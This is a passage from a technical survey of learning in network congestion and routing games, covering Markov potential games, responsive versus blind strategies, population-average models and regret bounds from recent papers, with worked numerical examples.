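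This gap affects a recent convergence theorem. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) study non-atomic games in which travellers follow policies, and give conditions under which such a game has a potential. They prove that a projected-gradient rule on the policies steadily improves this potential, and that every limit point of the rule satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum. They also state that every point satisfying these conditions is an equilibrium.

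But the gradient at a node is proportional to the traffic there, so the KKT conditions hold automatically at a node without traffic. Liu and colleagues notice this and argue that such a node does not matter because it has no effect on the game. But in the example above, the only good path runs through that node. The point $x=0,\,y=1$ satisfies the conditions, but every traveller could save 6 by changing both choices.

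Their rule reduces the danger by taking larger steps at nodes with little traffic, up to a fixed maximum. Without the maximum, the share of starting points that get stuck in the example would fall from 22 to about 5 per cent. Their experiments avoid the problem because travellers start in every state and every state always has some traffic. In one test with 200 states, 200 actions and 100 time steps, the rule brought the error below 0.001 in two iterations, while a standard averaging method took 23. But the error measure compares only actions that travellers already use, so it would also be zero at the false resting point.

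Chiu and colleagues' rule does not get stuck in this way, for two reasons. It calculates the cost-to-go as if travellers at later nodes made logit choices, whatever they are doing now, and logit choice keeps some traffic on every edge. Calculating this cost-to-go requires the costs of edges that a driver may never have used.

### Learning from one's own trips

Drivers who see only their own trips have to visit a node to learn about it, and a driver who chooses randomly at each node can take a very large number of trips to reach some nodes. Suppose 30 nodes stand in a row. At each, the driver can leave directly for the destination or continue, and only the final link, which continues from the last node, is fast. This network has just 31 paths. A driver who tosses a coin at every node uses the final link about once in a billion trips, whereas one who picks a whole path at random uses it about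 once in 31. The difficulty here comes from choosing at each node rather than from the number of paths.

The drivers in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games* (2020) are atomic and choose the next link at each junction. Liu and colleagues group this paper with studies that learn policies directly from simulations, which have had promising results on specific problems but provide no general framework.

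On a DAG, combining two earlier results gives a guarantee for atomic drivers with semi-bandit feedback. Each driver keeps an edge flow and updates it with the gradient rule of Panageas and colleagues, but chooses each edge using the matching local policy instead of drawing a whole path before leaving. Both methods use every edge with the same probability. The rule's cost estimates and the size of their errors depend only on those probabilities, so the polynomial bounds on regret and on the average deviation gain still hold.

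The rule also explores well in the row of 30 nodes. It keeps the probability of using each edge above a lower limit, which for the final edge means raising the probability of continuing at all 30 nodes together. The driver still chooses one edge at a time, but does not learn at each node separately, because each update can change the probabilities throughout the network.

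## Moves that respond to current congestion

The local policies in the last two sections fix the probabilities at each node before the trip starts. A driver who can see the traffic may prefer to decide at each junction, based on where the other drivers are. This driver still chooses among a few outgoing edges, but needs a choice for every traffic situation that could arise.

### Positions as the state of a game

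Lloyd Shapley introduced the standard model for such decisions, the Markov game or stochastic game, in 1953. At each step the players observe a state $s$, and each player $i$ picks an action $a_i$. Player $i$ then pays a cost $c_i(s,a)$, where $a$ lists everyone's actions, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the policies $\pi$, player $i$'s expected cost from state $s$ is

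$$J_i^\pi(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later costs, and we can set it to 1 for trips that end. We define Nash equilibrium as before, with policies as the strategies.

When players move through a graph, the state lists each player's current node, a player's actions are the edges leaving that node, and an edge's cost depends on how many players take it in the same step. With $n$ players and $|V|$ nodes, there are $|V|^n$ states. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players at each node matters, which reduces the count to $\binom{n+|V|-1}{n}$.

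| Players on 20 nodes | Joint positions | Ways to distribute interchangeable players |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,540 |
| 10 | about $1.02\times10^{13}$ | 20,030,010 |
| 100 | about $1.3\times10^{130}$ | about $4.9\times10^{21}$ |

A fixed local policy needs 20 entries, one for each node the player could be at. With ten players, a responsive policy needs an entry for each combination of the player's node and the 6,906,900 possible distributions of the other nine, or about 138 million entries. Choosing one edge at a time therefore avoids the long list of paths, but responding to traffic can require a list just as long.

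Many of these positions may never occur. Three players who start together on the 30-stage chain are always at the same node, so they reach only 31 joint positions.

### Sharing an edge only at the same time

*Dynamic network congestion games* (Bertrand, Markey and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which players add to each other's cost on an edge only if they use it in the same step. Every edge takes one step to cross, whatever its load. In the first example, two players use the same last edge, but one takes a detour and arrives a step later. The edge costs each of them 4, whereas it would cost each of them 8 in an ordinary congestion game. A player may even gain by going round in a circle to let others pass.

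A blind strategy follows a fixed path whatever the other players do. With blind strategies, we can turn this game into an ordinary network congestion game by giving each junction one copy per time step, like the acyclic copies in the previous section. Two players then share an edge of the larger graph only if they use the same road at the same time. A map with 60 edges and a limit of 40 steps becomes an acyclic graph with 2,400 edges, so the edge-flow methods described earlier still work.

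Rosenthal's potential, summed over all steps, proves that these games always have pure equilibria in blind strategies. Bertrand and colleagues also prove that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players may respond to one another, because if everyone else follows a fixed path, a player can work out all the traffic in advance and learns nothing by watching it.

This argument fails for mixed strategies. Suppose each player on the two-stage chain takes both upper links with probability 3/4 and both lower links otherwise. Every path then has an expected cost of 5, so this is an equilibrium if players commit to paths. But a player who sees which links the others took in the first stage knows which they will take in the second. That player should take the lower link in the second stage only if both others took the upper link in the first, which lowers the expected cost of the second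 stage from 2.5 to 2.22. Under the matching local policy, players draw each link separately, so seeing the others' first links doesn't help predict their second.

### Equilibria that depend on threats

Players who can respond to one another's moves can also punish one another. Suppose A goes up alone in the first stage of the two-stage chain, then goes down in the second while B and C go up. A's cost is 3.5, and B and C each have a cost of 4.5. The total is 12.5, compared with 13 in every pure equilibrium in path strategies.

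B could reduce its cost by 0.5 by also going up in the first stage. But if A and C then take the upper link in the second stage, B's cost there is 2.5 instead of 2, so B gains nothing. The same threat deters C. With 30 stages, A can go up alone in the first 29, and the total cost is 180.5 instead of 195. The lowest possible total is 180.

This threat is credible because having two players on the upper link and one on the lower is an equilibrium of each remaining stage. Some threats are not credible, as in an example from Bertrand and colleagues. Player 1 has a cost of 10 and could reduce it to 9 by switching routes. Player 2 deters the switch by threatening to follow, which would give each of them a cost of 16. But if player 1 did switch, player 2 would do better not to follow, with a cost of 13. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium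 after every possible history.

Bertrand and colleagues find a responsive equilibrium with a total cost of 36 in a game where every blind equilibrium costs more. Searching for such improvements is expensive:

| Task, when all players share a source and a destination | Published upper bound |
|---|---|
| Find some Nash equilibrium | time polynomial in the number of players and the size of the costs |
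| Decide whether a Nash equilibrium has a cost below a given limit | exponential memory |
| Decide the same for a subgame-perfect equilibrium | doubly exponential memory |

These bounds look so bad partly because the input gives the number of players in binary. A million players take only 20 binary digits, yet they have $|V|^{1{,}000{,}000}$ joint positions. For a fixed number of players, the Nash problem takes time polynomial in the size of the graph and of the costs. The bounds apply to particular algorithms and do not rule out better ones.

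### Why a potential in every state is not enough

A Markov game is a Markov potential game if it has one function $\Phi$ of all the policies that tracks every player's cost over the whole future. If player $i$ changes from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and nobody else changes policy, then

$$J_i^{\pi'}(s)-J_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\pi'}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s)$$

for every starting state. Players who improve their policies one at a time then lower $\Phi$, just as they lower Rosenthal's potential in an ordinary congestion game.

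Adding up the potentials of the separate steps may not give a potential for the whole game, because a player's move also changes the next state, and that change can affect players differently. Suppose A and B each choose one of two roads with no delay. If they choose the same road, a traffic signal then makes A wait for one minute. Otherwise B waits. The delays in each state are those of a congestion game, and neither player has any more choices after the first move. But A wants the roads to differ and B wants them to match, so one of them can always avoid the wait by switching. A potential would have to fall with every such switch, which is impossible because there are only four combinations of roads.

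The sum of the stage potentials also fails to track costs when other players respond. In the two-stage chain arrangement with the threat, the sum is 11.5. If B goes up in the first stage and the others retaliate, the sum falls to 11, but B's cost stays at 4.5.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves that in general discounted Markov games, independent learners cannot compute even a coarse correlated equilibrium to inverse-polynomial accuracy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that the hardest problems in PPAD take nearly exponential time. The paper also gives a method that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is between polynomial and exponential. The usual regret argument fails because a player who changes policy also changes which states they will encounter.

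### Roads with conditions of their own

One way to restrict the problem is to give states to the roads instead of the travellers. In the Markov congestion games of Cui and colleagues, each road has a state, for example clear or blocked by an accident. Its next state depends only on its current state and the number of travellers using it, and roads change state independently of each other. At every step, travellers see the states and choose a set of roads.

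If each link of the 30-stage chain has two possible conditions, there are $2^{60}$, or about $1.2\times10^{18}$, joint conditions. Because the links change independently, a learner can study each link's transitions separately. Cui and colleagues prove that under semi-bandit feedback, the Nash regret is of order

$$m\Big(\sum_e S_e\Big)\sqrt{nH^3T},$$

plus a term that grows at most logarithmically with $T$. Here $m$ is the number of roads, $S_e$ is the number of conditions of road $e$, and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The sum is 120 on the chain, so the joint conditions no longer matter for the amount of experience required.

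Like their centralised algorithm for ordinary congestion games, this method needs a central authority.

In the routing version of these games, players choose complete paths at every step. The same paths are always available, so the games also don't model travellers partway through a trip, who can use only the roads that leave their current node. The road conditions can't store a traveller's position, because they depend on how many players used each road, not on which players did.

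### Learning from one's own costs

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) removed the central authority and allowed the potential to be slightly inexact. In a Markov $\alpha$-potential game, the change in a player's cost and the change in the potential may differ by up to $\alpha$. Every game satisfies this definition if $\alpha$ is large enough, so it is useful only when $\alpha$ is small.

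Each player sees the current state and their own costs, but not the others' actions or policies. In each state, players separately apply multiplicative weights to the estimated long-run costs of their actions, with a lower limit on every probability. In the episodic version, all policies stay fixed until the players have visited every state a required number of times. In the online version, players update after every step, but only for the state they are in.

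For the episodic version, Etesami bounds the equilibrium gap, which is the largest deviation gain when the strategies are policies. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the average gap over $T$ episodes is with high probability at most

$$C\,T^{-1/4}+\frac{(nA(1+\lambda))^{1/3}}{1-\gamma}\,b^{2/3}+\frac{\sqrt n\,A^{1/3}(1+\lambda)^{2/3}}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha^{1/6}+\frac{\lambda(1+\lambda)}{1-\gamma}.$$

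Here $A$ is the largest number of actions, $b$ is an upper bound on the systematic error in the cost estimates, and $\lambda=\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The number $\delta$ is the most that one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the online version, the average gap falls like $T^{-2/15}$, plus similar terms, where $T$ is the number of single steps.

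Only the first term shrinks with experience. Reducing it to a tenth takes $10^4$ times as many episodes, and the episodes also get longer as the target gets stricter. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 episodes, the theorem requires 16,000 visits to every state in each episode. If there are 20 million states, as for ten interchangeable players on 20 nodes, that takes at least $3.2\times10^{15}$ steps in total. Since the number of visits per episode grows like $\sqrt T$, the gap falls only like the number of steps to the power $-1/6$. This is not much faster than the online rate, which needs about 32 million times as many steps for a tenfold reduction.

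Etesami's bound does not have the factor, found in many earlier results, that can grow with the number of states. But in the episodic version, the number of states still determines how long an episode lasts.

The other terms limit where the theorem is useful. If costs per step lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no gap can exceed 10. For the last term to be at most 1, $\delta$ must be below about one per cent. Travellers on a graph have $\delta=1$, because a player who takes a different road always ends up at a different node. The last term is then 900, far above the largest possible gap, so the bound is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that play can always return to every state, which is false if travellers stop at their destinations and never set out again.

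The dependence on $\alpha$ is just as demanding. With ten players, two actions and very little individual influence, $\alpha$ must be below about $2.5\times10^{-10}$ to keep its term below 1. Etesami improves the bound, replacing the sixth root of $\alpha$ with $\alpha$ itself, for games whose potential is, up to an error of $\alpha$, the discounted sum of a potential in each state.

The Markov congestion games of Cui and colleagues have this better structure if each player has little effect on the roads' future conditions. Etesami shows that players in these games can learn online from their own realised costs, and that the approximation terms vanish as this effect tends to zero. In one application, job owners repeatedly choose among shared machines whose speeds or queues vary. This fits the theorem better than a road trip, because one more job may hardly change a machine's future condition,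 while a turn at a junction always changes the driver's position.

### Replacing positions with population averages

With a continuum of travellers, players don't need to track individual positions, because they can predict the share of travellers at each node and time step from the policies. A policy then needs only one entry per node and time step, or 800 entries for 20 nodes and 40 steps.

Liu and colleagues ask when such a population game has a potential like the one Martin Beckmann and others used for ordinary traffic in 1956. Let $x_t(s,a)$ be the share of travellers who are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at time $t$, and let $R(s,a,x_t)$ be the expected reward, which in a traffic game is the negative of the cost. They require two conditions.

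The reward condition is that an extra traveller using $(s',a')$ changes the reward of $(s,a)$ exactly as much as an extra traveller using $(s,a)$ changes the reward of $(s',a')$. This holds if the cost of each road depends only on its own traffic. The transition condition is

$$\sum_{s'',a''}x_t(s'',a'')\,\frac{\partial P(s'\mid s'',a'',x_t)}{\partial x_t(s,a)}=0,$$

which means that adding travellers to one choice has no average effect on where the rest of the population goes next. If both conditions hold, each step has its own potential $\phi$, whose slopes are the rewards, and the whole game has the potential $\Phi=\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(x_t)$. On an ordinary road network the chosen road determines the next node, so the transition condition holds automatically.

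The potential argument fails when traffic affects where people end up. Suppose travellers choose between a nearby car park, which is free, and a distant one that costs 0.3. If a share $x$ goes to the nearby one, each of them finds it full with probability $x/2$ and then loses 1. At equilibrium, $x/2=0.3$, so 60 per cent try the nearby car park. But the function $\Phi$ built from the separate steps is best at 30 per cent, because optimising it takes into account how each extra driver reduces the others' chances of finding a space, which drivers ignore when they choose for themselves.

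At 30 per cent, the nearby car park has an expected cost of 0.15 and the distant one costs 0.3. Liu and colleagues call this an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=0.15$, because the costs of the two options in use differ by that amount. They prove that every point satisfying the optimality conditions is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if the reward condition holds, and they give bounds on $\varepsilon$.

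This definition ignores unused options. Suppose each traveller loses 0.3 on a main road or 0.1 on a shortcut, and if a share $y$ uses the shortcut, everybody also loses 1 with probability $y$. The value of $\Phi$ is best when nobody uses the shortcut. Only one option is then in use, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, yet any single traveller could save 0.2 by taking the shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unused options need an extra condition. Without it, a small $\varepsilon$ does not show that travellers would keep to the solution.

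A test of the theory uses an artificial game with six states, six actions and ten steps, in which one parameter controls how badly the transition condition fails. The error is zero when the condition holds and becomes positive as soon as it fails, but hardly grows as the violation gets larger. The bound on the error that can be computed before solving the problem is very loose. It is about 2.5 even when the condition holds exactly and the choice of action has only a moderate effect on the next state, although rewards in a single step vary by less than 2. A bound computed from the solution is much closer to the actual error, and is correctly zero when the condition holds.

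In the convergence tests, when all travellers switch to their best reply at once, they never settle. The standard averaging method fails to reach the error target within 100 iterations in any of the 20-step games, while the projected-gradient rule reaches it in two. As before, the error compares only actions in use.

### When responding is worth its price

Population averages work well because ordinary fluctuations matter less as each player's share of the load shrinks. In the mixed equilibrium where players repeat their first link, one of three players can save about 11 per cent of the second stage's cost by watching the first stage. With 300 players who each add a hundredth as much load, the saving is about 1 per cent. The number of joint positions also rises steeply with the number of players, so responding in detail to every other driver gets harder as the benefit shrinks.

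Accidents, by contrast, do not average out over travellers. Including them also adds much less to the size of a population policy. One road that is either clear or blocked only doubles that size, because traffic is predictable once the road's condition is known.

But information about an accident may help only the few who have it. Suppose three units of traffic use two roads whose delays equal their loads, and an accident adds 2 to the first road's delay on a quarter of days. If nobody can see accidents, the average delay is 1.75. A single informed traveller would average 1.375. If everybody is informed, the average returns to 1.75, because travellers crowd onto whichever road looks better.

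If the accident adds 10 instead, informing everyone lowers the average delay from 2.75 to 1.875, because informed travellers all avoid the blocked road, which uninformed travellers still use. I would therefore give major disruptions much higher priority than the positions of individual drivers when deciding what to include in the state.

With a few large players, such as delivery fleets, positions may be worth observing, but a player doesn't have to observe all of them. If each of ten players sees only their own node and how many others are at the end of each of two outgoing roads, there are $20\times55=1{,}100$ cases instead of 138 million. But what a player sees no longer determines what happens next, so Etesami's theorem, which assumes that every player observes the full state, does not apply.

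There are guarantees for some games with limited observation. Etesami describes earlier work on players whose states evolve independently and who affect one another only through payoffs, which fits travellers who respond to their own position and ignore everyone else's. These players can learn from their own payoffs in polynomial time, though the general guarantee uses a weaker measure, a weighted average of the equilibrium gap. Etesami also cites a method by Jordan and Kamgarpour for players who see their own state only partially and respond to a short history of observations. Its sample and computing requirements are quasi-polynomial, and it requires that old observations quickly become less important.
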